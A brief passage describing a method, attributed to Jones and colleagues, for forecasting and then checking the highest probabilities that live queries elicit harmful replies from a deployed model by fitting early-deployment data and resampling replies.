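Elicitation probabilities might make forecasts easier to check. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest ones during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive. A developer could fit the line to the first week's queries, forecast the highest probability for the following month, and then measure that probability by resampling replies to live queries, without waiting for a user to receive a harmful reply.
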